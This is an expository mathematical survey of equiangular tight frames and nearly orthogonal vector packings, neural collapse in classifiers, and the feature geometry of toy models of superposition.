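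A real ETF of n vectors in d dimensions, with m = n − d ≥ 2, must satisfy n ≤ m(m+1)/2. The bound doesn't apply to the simplex, where m = 1, because its complement has overlap 1 and Gerzon's proof requires an overlap below 1. In 768 dimensions, the bound rules out real ETFs with 770 to 807 vectors.

In this range just above d, the Welch bound is too low, and a newer bound by Boris Bukh and Christopher Cox improves on it. Magsino, Mixon and Parshall (2019) explain how it arises in *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound*. Let y₁, …, yₙ be a tight frame in n − d dimensions whose rows are perpendicular to those of W. For each i, the products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩⟨yⱼ, yᵢ⟩ sum to zero over all j. The term for j = i is ‖yᵢ‖², so if W has coherence c, the absolute overlaps of yᵢ with the other y vectors must total at least ‖yᵢ‖²/c. A small c therefore requires large overlaps among the y vectors, but tightness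 limits how large they can be. For six vectors in four complex dimensions, the Bukh–Cox bound is 0.323 and the Welch bound is 0.316.

### Tests for real ETFs

Real ETFs must satisfy a stricter integrality condition. The Gram matrix of a real ETF is I + cS, where S has zeros on the diagonal and ±1 elsewhere. The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 0 with multiplicity n − d and n/d with multiplicity d, so S has eigenvalues −1/c with multiplicity n − d and (n−d)/(dc) with multiplicity d.

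If an integer matrix has an irrational eigenvalue, its conjugates are also eigenvalues and occur equally often, as √5 and −√5 do. When n ≠ 2d, the two eigenvalues of S occur unequally often, so they must be rational, and a rational eigenvalue of an integer matrix is an integer. If also 1 < d < n − 1, a parity argument shows that both are odd. Then 1/c = √(d(n−1)/(n−d)) and √((n−d)(n−1)/d) must be odd integers, so the overlap c can be 1/3 or 1/5 but not 1/4. Gerzon's limit in five dimensions is fifteen vectors, which would require 1/c = √7, so no ETF reaches it.

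When n = 2d, a real equiangular tight frame can exist only if d is odd and 2d − 1 is a sum of two squares. The six diagonals of the icosahedron, in 3 dimensions, meet this condition because 5 = 4 + 1. The condition rules out 22 vectors in 11 dimensions because 21 is not a sum of two squares.

For n = d(d+1)/2, the first condition simplifies to √(d+2) being odd. Above three dimensions, an ETF at Gerzon's limit can therefore exist only for d = 7, 23, 47, 79, 119 and so on. The vectors of such an ETF, together with their opposites, are spread so evenly that any polynomial of degree up to five has the same average over them as over the whole sphere, a property that *Existence and nonexistence of spherical 5-designs of minimal type* (2025) uses. Such ETFs exist in 7 and 23 dimensions. Makhnev ruled out 47, and Bannai, Munemasa and Venkov ruled out a family of dimensions that includes 79. The smallest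 dimension these results leave undecided is 119.

Real ETFs also correspond exactly to certain graphs. The graph is built by choosing one vector, reversing any others that overlap negatively with it, and then removing the chosen vector. Each remaining vector becomes a point, and two points are connected if their vectors overlap negatively. The resulting graph is strongly regular, which means every point has the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours two points share depends only on whether they are connected. For the icosahedron's diagonals the graph is a pentagon. For the 28 vectors it has 27 points with 10 neighbours each.

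Questions about real ETFs are therefore questions about graphs, and some are hard to answer. The odd-number conditions allow real ETFs of 76 vectors in 19 dimensions and 96 vectors in 20 dimensions, but Fickus and Mixon report that later work has ruled out both. A complex ETF of 76 vectors in 19 dimensions does exist.

### Building ETFs from combinatorial designs

Apart from perpendicular sets and simplices, every infinite family of equiangular tight frames that Fickus and colleagues knew of in 2017 involved some kind of combinatorial design. Strongly regular graphs are one source of these frames, and two others can be illustrated with small examples.

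A *Steiner system* is a set of points grouped into blocks of equal size, so that any two points lie together in exactly one block. The smallest interesting one, the Fano plane, has seven points and seven blocks of three, with each point in three blocks. To build a frame from it, we assign one coordinate to each block. Each point then gets a tetrahedron whose corners have coordinates ±1/√3 in the three dimensions for its blocks and zero elsewhere. Two corners of the same tetrahedron overlap by −1/3. Corners of different tetrahedra overlap by ±1/3, because their points share exactly one block and so they share exactly one nonzero coordinate. The seven tetrahedra have four corners each, which gives 28 vectors in seven dimensions, again with every overlap of size 1/3.

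Every Steiner ETF is a union of simplices in this way. The simplices lie in subspaces that are not perpendicular to each other, unlike those in an orthogonal sum of simplices. A real Steiner ETF requires a simplex whose coordinates all have the same absolute value. Such a simplex exists only if there is a matching Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows.

*Difference sets* give complex ETFs. The set {1, 2, 4} is a difference set modulo 7 because every nonzero remainder is the difference of two of its members in exactly one way. Let ω ≠ 1 be a complex number with ω⁷ = 1, and form the vectors (ωʲ, ω²ʲ, ω⁴ʲ)/√3 for j = 0, …, 6. The squared overlap of any two distinct vectors is 1/9 times a sum of nine powers of ω. Three of these powers are 1, and the other six are the remaining seventh roots of 1, which add up to −1. The squared overlap is therefore 2/9, the square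 of the Welch bound for seven vectors in three dimensions. The vectors thus form an ETF in three complex dimensions, although no seven-vector ETF exists in three real dimensions.

### What is known about complex ETFs

Far fewer tests exist for complex ETFs. Until 2026, the only known tests were Gerzon's limit, the same limit applied to the complement, and a computer calculation that excluded eight vectors in three dimensions. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026), in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames*, then proved that the number of vectors in a complex ETF in d dimensions cannot be strictly between d² − d + 1 and d². They credit the argument to an internal OpenAI model, but they wrote the paper and take responsibility for it.

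As in the step from real ETFs to graphs, the proof adjusts the vectors so that all the others have the same positive overlap with the first, then removes their components along it. This leaves n − 1 vectors in d − 1 dimensions. In the real case their overlaps take only two values, which define the graph. In the complex case the overlaps vary, but one linear equation relates their squared sizes to their real parts. The matrix of squared sizes has rank at most (d−1)² and the matrix of real parts has rank at most 2(d−1). Comparing the two ranks gives n ≤ d² − d + 1 unless n = d².

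In three complex dimensions, ETFs exist for exactly 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 vectors, and proving this no longer requires a computer search. Five vectors would require five equiangular lines in two complex dimensions, where at most four exist, and eight falls into the new gap. Multiplying each cyclic shift of v = (0, 1, −1)/√2 coordinate by coordinate by (1, 1, 1), (1, ζ, ζ²) and (1, ζ², ζ), where ζ is a non-real cube root of 1, gives the nine-vector ETF. The squared overlap between any two of its vectors is 1/4.

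Gerhard Zauner conjectured in 1999 that d² equiangular lines exist in every complex dimension d. In their survey, Fickus and Mixon could list exact solutions only for dimensions up to 17 and five larger ones. Appleby, Flammia and Kopp (2025), in *A Constructive Approach to Zauner's Conjecture via the Stark Conjectures*, gave a construction for all d > 3 that works if two conjectures in number theory are true. *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms I* (2026) proves a special case of one of them. Van Loo and Oggier (2026) state in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)* that other recent papers supply everything the construction needs, which would prove Zauner's conjecture. These proofs are very new, so the claim deserves some caution.

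ETFs of 2d vectors are better understood, but there is still no general proof that they exist. Fallon and Iverson conjectured that complex ETFs of this size exist in every dimension d ≥ 2. *New constructions of optimal arrangements of 2d lines in ℂᵈ* (Glazyrin, 2026) reports that the conjecture holds for every d up to 165. Glazyrin's constructions, some found with AI assistance, give explicit vectors for d = 93 and d = 105, two of the four dimensions up to 150 where none were known. For most other combinations of n and d that pass the known tests, nobody knows whether a complex ETF exists.

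### How many vectors fit within a tolerance

Few uses of nearly perpendicular vectors need all overlaps to be equal. Suppose that they may have any size up to a tolerance ε. If ε is below 1/√d, solving the Welch bound for n gives

n ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²).

*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) derives the same limit from a theorem by Noga Alon. At a tolerance of ε = 1/√(2d), at most 2d − 1 vectors fit, fewer than twice the d vectors that can be mutually orthogonal.

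Far more vectors can fit if the tolerance ε is larger, as a random construction shows. Suppose each vector has d coordinates of size 1/√d with independent random signs. The inner product of two such vectors is (s₁ + … + s_d)/d, where each sᵢ is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tsᵢ) is (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which is at most exp(t²/2). The average of exp(t(s₁ + … + s_d)) is therefore at most exp(dt²/2), so the probability that the sum exceeds dε is at most exp(dt²/2 − tdε). This bound is smallest at t = ε, where it equals exp(−dε²/2). By symmetry, the same bound holds for sums below −dε, so the inner product exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2).

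Since n vectors form fewer than n²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs outside the tolerance is less than n² exp(−dε²/2). If n is at most exp(dε²/4), this is less than one, so some choice of signs has no such pair. One can also double the exponent by deleting vectors. Draw N = exp(dε²/2)/2 of them. On average, fewer than N/2 pairs exceed the tolerance, and removing one vector from each leaves at least

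N/2 = exp(dε²/2)/4 vectors.

The same kind of calculation underlies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection of n points into a constant times log(n)/ε² dimensions nearly preserves all the distances between them.

The exponential guarantee is weak when ε is small. In 768 dimensions, the last formula guarantees about 260 trillion vectors at ε = 0.3 and 1.2 million at ε = 0.2, but only 12 at ε = 0.1, which is fewer than the 768 that can be exactly perpendicular.

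Alon also proved a limit in the other direction. The Gram matrix of nearly perpendicular vectors is close to the identity, but its rank is at most d. As *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014) states his theorem, an n-by-n matrix with diagonal entries of at least 1/2 and all others at most ε in size has rank at least

C · log n / (ε² log(1/ε)),

where C is a fixed constant and ε lies between 1/(2√n) and 1/4. For Gram matrices, the proof raises every entry to a power r, as for Welch's higher bounds, with r large enough that εʳ is at most 1/√n. The new matrix is so close to the identity that its rank must be at least n/2, and the earlier limit on that rank, (d+r−1)!/(r!(d−1)!), is large enough only if d satisfies Alon's inequality.

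Alon's theorem implies that at most exp(C ε² log(1/ε) d) vectors fit, where C is a constant. Random vectors achieve exp(ε²d/2)/4. For a fixed tolerance ε, the number that fit is therefore exponential in d, and the exponents of the two bounds differ by at most a constant factor. When ε shrinks as d grows, the ratio of the exponents grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

A construction from polynomials shows that this factor cannot always be removed. It uses a finite field with q elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The vectors have q² coordinates, one for each pair (x, y) of elements. Each polynomial p of degree at most r gives a vector with 1/√q at each position where y = p(x) and zeros elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree at no more than r places, so their vectors overlap by at most r/q. This gives qʳ⁺¹ vectors with ε²d = r². If r stays fixed while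 q grows, the number of vectors grows without limit although ε²d does not change, so no upper bound on the number of vectors can depend on ε²d alone.

### 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions

The smallest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and activation vectors of 768 numbers. If every token had its own unit vector, the Welch bound on the coherence would be 0.0358, which corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees. An ETF of this size would be within Gerzon's limit of 295,296 vectors, but it fails the whole-number test because 768 · 50,256/49,489 is about 779.9, which is not the square of an odd number.

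Random vectors in 768 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√768, or 0.0361, which is less than 1% above the Welch bound. In general, their average squared overlap is (n−1)/(n−d) times the smallest possible average, and this ratio approaches 1 as n grows.

The largest overlap is larger than the typical one because 50,257 vectors form about 1.26 billion pairs, and even very unlikely overlaps occur among so many. Setting n = exp(dε²/4) gives the estimate √(4 ln n/d), or about 0.24. This is slightly too high, and a more exact count of rare events gives about 0.22 for a typical draw. Drawing twice as many vectors and deleting those that overlap too much lowers the largest overlap to 0.18.

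The polynomial construction does better still. With q = 27 and r = 3, it gives 531,441 vectors in 729 dimensions, more than ten times the vocabulary size, and no two overlap by more than 3/27 ≈ 0.11.

| Vectors | Root-mean-square overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound, which no real set of this size reaches | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Random signs | 0.036 | about 0.22 |
| Random signs, offenders deleted | about 0.036 | at most 0.18 |
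| Polynomials of degree up to 3 | about 0.052 | at most 0.11 |

Random directions therefore have almost the lowest possible average overlap, but their worst pair overlaps about twice as much as necessary. The polynomial vectors have no negative coordinates, so they all point partly in the same direction. This raises their average overlap, even though no single pair is very close.

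## Neural collapse and why class means form a simplex

A classifier's cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training. They found four regularities that emerge during it, which they collectively call neural collapse.

Suppose there are n classes with m training examples each. Let h be the last-layer activation of an example, μ_c the mean of class c and μ the global mean. M is the d-by-n matrix whose columns are the centred class means μ_c − μ, and W is the matrix whose columns are the output weights w_c. As training continues:

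1. The variation within each class vanishes. The average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples, called the within-class covariance Σ_W, approaches zero.
2. The centred class means form a simplex ETF. Their lengths ‖μ_c − μ‖ become equal, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(n−1).
3. The output weights align with the centred class means, so that W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ approaches zero. Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.
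4. The network picks the class whose mean is nearest to h. The class with the largest ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c is the one with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖.

The last two properties follow from the first two. Papyan and colleagues prove that once the activations have collapsed to a simplex, the best output weights for them are the centred class means themselves, up to scale. This holds for squared loss and also for the classifier that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches. The biases then cancel the global mean, so the score of class c is proportional to ⟨μ_c − μ, h − μ⟩, apart from a constant that all classes share. The distance to a class mean satisfies

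‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ, h − μ⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ‖².

The first term doesn't depend on c. The last term doesn't either, because the centred means have equal length. The class with the highest score is therefore the one with the nearest mean.

### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifiers. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, ResNets add each block's input to its output, and DenseNets pass the output of each layer on to many later ones. They used seven datasets, ranging from MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs. Every class in a dataset had the same number of examples, which meant discarding some images from MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet.

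Training lasted 350 passes through the data, or 300 for ImageNet, with a small weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights). The researchers trained 480 networks in all, trying 25 learning rates for each combination of network and dataset, or 10 for ImageNet. For each combination, they kept the trained network with the lowest final test error. They counted the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images can prevent accuracy from reaching 100%.

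They plotted six quantities over the course of training, each of which is zero at full collapse:

| What it tests | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average |
| Equal angles | Standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes |
| Widest possible angles | Average of the absolute value of cosine + 1/(n−1) |
| Within-class variation | Trace of Σ_W times the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class means, divided by n |
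| Alignment | Squared size of W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ |
| Nearest class mean | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

The first three apply to both the class means and the output weights. The curves fall towards zero across the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the within-class variation keeps shrinking long after the terminal phase begins. The evidence shows a trend towards a limit, and how close training gets to that limit depends on the network, the dataset and the length of training.

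For the class means, the third quantity adds little to the first two. Centred class means sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine must be −1/(n−1). Wide angles are also expected in a high-dimensional space. The last layer of a ResNet for the ten-class dataset CIFAR10 typically has 512 numbers, and ten random directions in 512 dimensions, once centred, already have cosines near −1/9, with a scatter of about 0.04. The result that needs explaining is that training removes this scatter, leaving the mean for cats as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

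### The proof for unit vectors

Analysing a whole network is difficult, so most theory uses the *unconstrained features model*, which Dustin Mixon, Hans Parshall and Jianzong Pi introduced in 2020. It discards every layer except the last and treats the activations h as free variables, optimised together with the output weights. This is justified because a large network can produce almost any activations for its training examples. The model uses the training labels but not the images.

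Lu and Steinerberger (2020) proved in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* that the simplex is optimal in this model when all vectors have length one. The following proof uses their two main steps but ends with a shorter argument.

Take one example per class at first, with activation h_c, and leave out the biases. The scores are s⟨w_j, h_c⟩ for some fixed scale s > 0. The cross-entropy loss on the example of class c is then

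ℓ_c = log(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(−s⟨w_c − w_j, h_c⟩)).

The loss depends only on the gaps ⟨w_c − w_j, h_c⟩ between the correct class's score and the scores of the n − 1 wrong classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input. If the function is strictly convex, the two are equal only when all the inputs are the same.

The exponential function is strictly convex, so replacing the gaps by their average g_c cannot increase the loss:

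ℓ_c ≥ log(1 + (n−1)exp(−s·g_c)).

The function log(1 + (n−1)exp(−s·g)) is also convex in g. A second use of Jensen's inequality, this time over the n classes, gives

average loss ≥ log(1 + (n−1)exp(−s·g)),

where g is now the average of all the g_c.

The remaining step is to find how large g can be. If w̄ and h̄ are the averages of the output weights and the activations, then

g = (1/(n−1)) · Σ_c ⟨w_c − w̄, h_c − h̄⟩.

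An inner product is at most half the sum of the two squared lengths. The squared lengths ‖w_c − w̄‖² add up to n − n‖w̄‖², which is at most n, and the same holds for the activations. So g is at most n/(n−1), and

average loss ≥ log(1 + (n−1)exp(−s·n/(n−1))).

For three classes and s = 1 the bound is 0.37, the loss computed earlier for the triangle.

Equality puts strong conditions on the vectors. The last step requires w̄ = h̄ = 0 and h_c = w_c for every class. The first use of Jensen's inequality requires w_c to have the same inner product with all the other output weights. Since the vectors sum to zero, this inner product must be −1/(n−1). The only minimisers are therefore simplex ETFs, which exist if n is at most d + 1. (Other arrangements take over when there are more classes.)

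If each class has m examples, we can sort the training examples into m groups that each contain one example of every class. The bound applies to each group, and all groups share the same output weights. The bound is reached in every group only if every example of class c has the activation w_c, so the variation within classes also vanishes. This sorting requires classes of equal size.

### Why perpendicular vectors lose

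Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Lowering a wrong class's score from zero to a negative number therefore raises the correct class's probability. Ten classes in 512 dimensions could have ten perpendicular directions, with no overlap, but negative overlap between classes is better.

When the activations equal the output weights, the simplex widens the gap between the correct score and the others by the factor n/(n−1) found earlier, so for ten classes the gap is 1.11s instead of s. Two perpendicular unit vectors are √2 ≈ 1.414 apart, and two corners of the ten-point simplex are √(20/9) ≈ 1.491 apart. At s = 5 the loss is 0.059 for the perpendicular vectors and 0.034 for the simplex. Perpendicular vectors would reach the same loss as the simplex if s were a ninth larger, so the simplex has an advantage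 only when something limits or penalises length.

Ten perpendicular unit vectors have a mean of squared length 1/10, and each vector includes this mean as a component. This shared component adds the same amount to every class's score, so it doesn't help separate the classes. The vectors of a simplex average to zero, so their whole length helps separate the classes, and ten of them need only nine dimensions.

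### Centring

Subtracting their mean from perpendicular vectors of equal length turns them into a simplex, as in the construction from the standard basis vectors. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the simplex of neural collapse as orthogonal vectors with their global mean projected out.

Centring is essential in many real networks because the last-layer activations come out of a ReLU. None of their coordinates is negative, so no two class means can have a negative inner product, and the raw means cannot form a simplex around the origin. They can form one around their global mean. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, show how the biases compensate for this offset. If the class means form a simplex around the origin, adding a suitable fixed vector a to every activation makes all coordinates non-negative,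 and setting each bias to −⟨w_c, a⟩ keeps all scores, and hence the loss, the same.

Class means that form a simplex after centring may or may not be perpendicular before it. Suppose the n centred means have length r and the global mean μ is perpendicular to all of them. The inner product of two raw class means is then ‖μ‖² − r²/(n−1). The raw means are perpendicular if ‖μ‖² equals r²/(n−1), and they point in similar directions if ‖μ‖² is much larger. Papyan and colleagues' definition of neural collapse allows both cases.

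### Whether training reaches the simplex

Knowing the minimum doesn't guarantee that training finds it. Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed lengths by weight decay, which is closer to practice, and minimise

average loss + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

where H contains all the activations and b the biases. They prove that for equally large classes and d ≥ n, every global minimum is a simplex with aligned output weights. If d is greater than n, every other point where the gradient vanishes is a *strict saddle*, from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The proof uses the spare dimensions, since it finds the downward direction among those perpendicular to all output weights. There are no inferior local minima to get stuck in, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely ends at a simplex.

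If the landscape is responsible, the choice of training algorithm should matter little. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, and all three produced neural collapse. It also appeared when they trained large networks on random labels. This supports treating the activations as free variables, since images that share a random label have nothing in common that could make their activations similar. The model penalises activations directly, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights in all layers. Zhu and colleagues argue that small weights also keep the activations small, and the two penalties gave similar results in their tests.

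Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, remove the penalties altogether. The loss then has no minimum, because longer vectors always reduce it further, and the question becomes which direction W and H take as they grow. Ji and colleagues study the *margin*, the smallest gap between a correct score and the highest wrong one over all training examples. They prove that

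margin ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(n−1)√m),

with equality only for neural collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. For a given total size, the simplex therefore separates the classes best.

They then follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the total loss falls below log 2, every training example has a probability above 1/2 for its correct class, so the training error is zero. After that, the direction of (W, H) can settle only where it meets the first-order conditions for finding the smallest vectors that reach a margin of 1. Some such directions are not simplices, and gradient flow can get stuck in one if it starts from a bad point. Ji and colleagues show that these are saddles too, so a small disturbance lets training escape. Their experiments on real networks without weight decay also showed neural collapse.

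Fixed lengths, weight decay and unlimited growth therefore all favour a simplex. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) introduces a loss defined on unit vectors and proves that, when d is at least n, the minimisers of this loss are simplices with aligned weights.

### What squared loss changes

With squared loss, the target score is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, so the loss fixes the scores themselves and not just their differences. Whether the class means form a simplex centered at the origin then depends on the biases.

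Suppose that weight decay is weak enough for the network to fit the targets almost exactly, and that the activations have collapsed to the columns of a matrix M, this time without centring. Without biases, WᵀM must be the identity matrix I. Since ‖W − M‖² cannot be negative,

‖W‖² + ‖M‖² ≥ 2 · trace(WᵀM) = 2n.

The smallest solution has W = M, so MᵀM = I and the class means are perpendicular. If biases are not penalized, the best ones add 1/n to every score. The product WᵀM then only has to equal I − J/n, where J is the matrix of ones. Its trace is n − 1, so the total size falls to 2(n−1), and MᵀM = I − J/n is the Gram matrix of a simplex, up to scale. Minimizing cross-entropy gives the simplex even without biases.

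Weight decay is not necessary here either. Nam and colleagues give an informal argument based on the fact that gradient flow keeps WWᵀ − HHᵀ constant. If training starts from very small values, this difference stays close to zero, and they conclude that the activations occupy only as many dimensions as there are classes. The same fact also fixes the angles. Let Y = WᵀH be the table of targets that the network ends up fitting. If WWᵀ = HHᵀ, then

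YᵀY = HᵀWWᵀH = (HᵀH)².

The entries of YᵀY are 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise. Its square root HᵀH therefore has 1/√m in place of each 1 and 0 elsewhere. Two activations of the same class each have squared length 1/√m, and their inner product is also 1/√m, so they are identical. Activations of different classes are perpendicular because their inner product is 0.

### Unequal classes

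The proof for unit vectors and the theorems of Zhu and colleagues both require classes of equal size. Papyan and colleagues tested only balanced data, so their experiments don't show what happens when class sizes differ.

In the extreme case, some classes are so rare that their own examples hardly affect the average loss. Their output weights then matter only through the scores they give to examples of the common classes. For every rare class, training favors small weights that give those examples low scores. With weight decay, the solution for given activations is unique, so all the rare classes receive the same output weights, and the network cannot tell them apart. Cong Fang, Hangfeng He, Qi Long and Weijie Su named this effect *minority collapse* in 2021. They found it in a version of the unconstrained features model that caps the total squared size of the weights and of the activations.

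Suppose there are no biases, the loss is half the average squared error, and both W and H have weight decay λ. Let N be the total number of examples and m_c the number in class c. The target matrix has one singular value √m_c for each class. In the optimal score matrix, each of these is smaller by Nλ, or zero if it was less than Nλ. A class therefore keeps its own direction only if √m_c is greater than Nλ, and otherwise disappears.

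With five classes of 5,000 examples each and five of 50, the means of the small classes become zero once λ reaches 0.00028, while those of the large classes stay nonzero until λ reaches 0.0028. Below the first threshold, all ten means are perpendicular but differ in length, so the centred means no longer form a regular simplex. Any imbalance in class size breaks the symmetry, well before classes merge.

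### More than one layer

The unconstrained features model has a single layer of weights. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends it to L layers after the free activations, with ReLUs between them, squared loss, no biases and weight decay on every layer. Without biases, full collapse makes the class means perpendicular in each layer. This is optimal for two classes or two layers, but in general not when there are more than two of each.

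This happens because weight decay over many layers favours using few directions. Suppose the product of L matrices must give a direction the strength σ. The penalty is smallest when each matrix contributes σ^(1/L), and the squared entries then add up to L·σ^(2/L). The penalty for a direction at one hundredth of full strength is 1% of the full-strength penalty with two matrices, and 40% with ten. As L grows, the total penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of directions in use, whatever their strength. This number is the rank, which is n for collapsed perpendicular means.

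Súkeník and colleagues constructed a solution with a much lower rank. For ten classes, it assigns each class a different pair of the numbers 1 to 5. In the intermediate layers, each class mean has equal positive entries in the two coordinates given by its pair and zeros elsewhere. The ten means therefore fit into five dimensions, but the means of two classes that share a number have cosine similarity 1/2.

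The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair of numbers. Each unit subtracts the entries at its own two numbers and adds the other three. Up to scale, its input is −2 for its own class, 0 for classes that share one number with it and +2 for classes that share none. The ReLU changes −2 to 0, which raises the rank from five to ten, so the output weights can again separate all the classes. The final class means are not perpendicular. After centring, their cosines are about −0.43 between classes that share no number and +0.05 between classes that share one, whereas in a simplex they would all be about −0.11.

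This kind of solution has a lower loss than full collapse when there are at least six classes and four or more layers, or at least ten classes and three layers. In experiments with four layers, solutions better than collapse appeared with as few as three classes. As in neural collapse, the variation within classes still vanishes in the last layer of every optimal solution.

Training finds low-rank solutions too. Súkeník and colleagues attached a plain four-layer network to a ResNet20 and trained it on CIFAR10, with weight decay only on the ResNet's output and the added layers. The class means in the added layers had rank 5 or 6, not 10. With weight decay on all weights and five added layers, the class means in the third added layer had rank 8 or 9 for CIFAR10 and 5 to 7 for MNIST. These runs used weight decays of 0.08 and 0.04, far above the 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used for the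 same datasets. With weak weight decay or wide layers, training often ended in full collapse even though a better solution existed.

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that when deep networks of this kind do collapse, a bias of the training procedure is responsible, because the collapsed solution isn't optimal. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to cross-entropy. They also show that collapsed solutions are more prevalent in the loss landscape than other critical configurations, and argue that this is why training often ends in one.

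The architecture also matters. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) takes the training data into account instead of treating activations as free variables. It covers ResNets and transformers (the architecture of most language models) that rescale their activations with LayerNorm. The global optima under weight decay are approximately collapsed for both cross-entropy and squared loss, and the approximation improves with depth, the opposite of what happens in plain layers. A likely reason is that both architectures add each block's input to its output. A direction can then pass through a block without using any weights, so keeping n directions adds little to the weight penalty, however many blocks there are. In experiments on image and language data, collapse also became more pronounced as the networks got deeper.

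The finding that variation within classes vanishes has the broadest support. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in each layer of plain networks, VGGs and ResNets. During training, the ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones, a pattern that appeared early and remained stable. They used the ratio to decide which late layers to replace with a single small one, and accuracy stayed about the same. The ratio doesn't measure the angles between class means, so it would be the same for a simplex and for the pair construction.

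## The arrangements of features in toy models of superposition

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has to reproduce a list of features from fewer numbers than there are features. Several features may be active at once, whereas a classifier has to pick only one class per example. Elhage and colleagues generate the inputs themselves, so they know the true features, which nobody does for a real network.

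Each input x has n entries. An entry is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The model compresses x to the d numbers h = Wx and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

This is the readout used earlier for the colour triangle, but here training chooses W and the biases b. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. The columns of W can have any length, and if column i has length near zero, the model does not represent feature i.

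Without the ReLU, superposition would never lower the loss. If all features are equally important and the biases are optimal, the average loss of the linear model is the variance of one feature times ‖I − WᵀW‖². Since WᵀW has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, at least n − d eigenvalues of I − WᵀW equal 1, so the loss is at least n − d times the variance. The model can reach this bound by giving d features perpendicular directions and dropping the rest, however sparse the inputs are.

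With the ReLU, the arrangement of features depends on their sparsity. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained models with five dimensions on 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the model represented only the five most important features, in perpendicular directions. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs of opposite vectors. At still higher sparsity, the important features also shared dimensions, and other arrangements appeared.

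### One active feature

The average loss splits into terms for inputs with no active feature, one active feature, two, and so on. When p is small, inputs with two or more active features are rare. Inputs with no active feature add to the loss only when a bias is positive, so most of the loss comes from inputs with exactly one active feature.

Suppose that only feature i is active, with strength t, and that the biases are zero. The output for feature i is then ‖wᵢ‖²t, where the correct value is t. The output for any other feature j is ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)t, where the correct value is zero. The average of t² is 1/3, so for equally important features the average loss over inputs with one active feature is

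L₁ = (1/(3n)) · Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)² ].

Elhage and colleagues call the two parts of the loss "feature benefit" and "interference". The first part is 0 for a feature whose vector has length 1, and 1 for a feature the model ignores. The second part counts only positive overlaps between vectors, so negative overlaps do not increase the loss.

L₁ is therefore zero for any set of unit vectors without positive overlaps, which Rankin's second bound limits to 2d vectors. The Welch bound does not determine whether L₁ is zero. Unit vectors along the six diagonals of the icosahedron reach the Welch bound, but at least five of their fifteen pairs overlap positively, whichever way each vector points along its diagonal. Without biases, their loss is at least 1/9, a third of the loss from ignoring every feature.

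For a fixed number of unit vectors and no biases, minimising L₁ amounts to arranging points on a sphere where each pair repels with energy ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)². Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The comparison is useful because several of the arrangements they found also solve the Thomson problem in three dimensions.

### Two active features

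If n is at most 2d, many arrangements have L₁ = 0, and the loss on inputs with two active features determines which of them is best. Elhage and colleagues only sketch this part of the loss, but the calculation is short for unit vectors without positive overlaps or biases.

Let two features with strengths s and t have the overlap −a. The output for the first is ReLU(s − at), so its error is the smaller of s and at. Averaged over s and t, the squared error is

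a²/3 − a³/6,

and the error on the second feature has the same average. All the inactive features receive zero or negative readings, which the ReLU removes.

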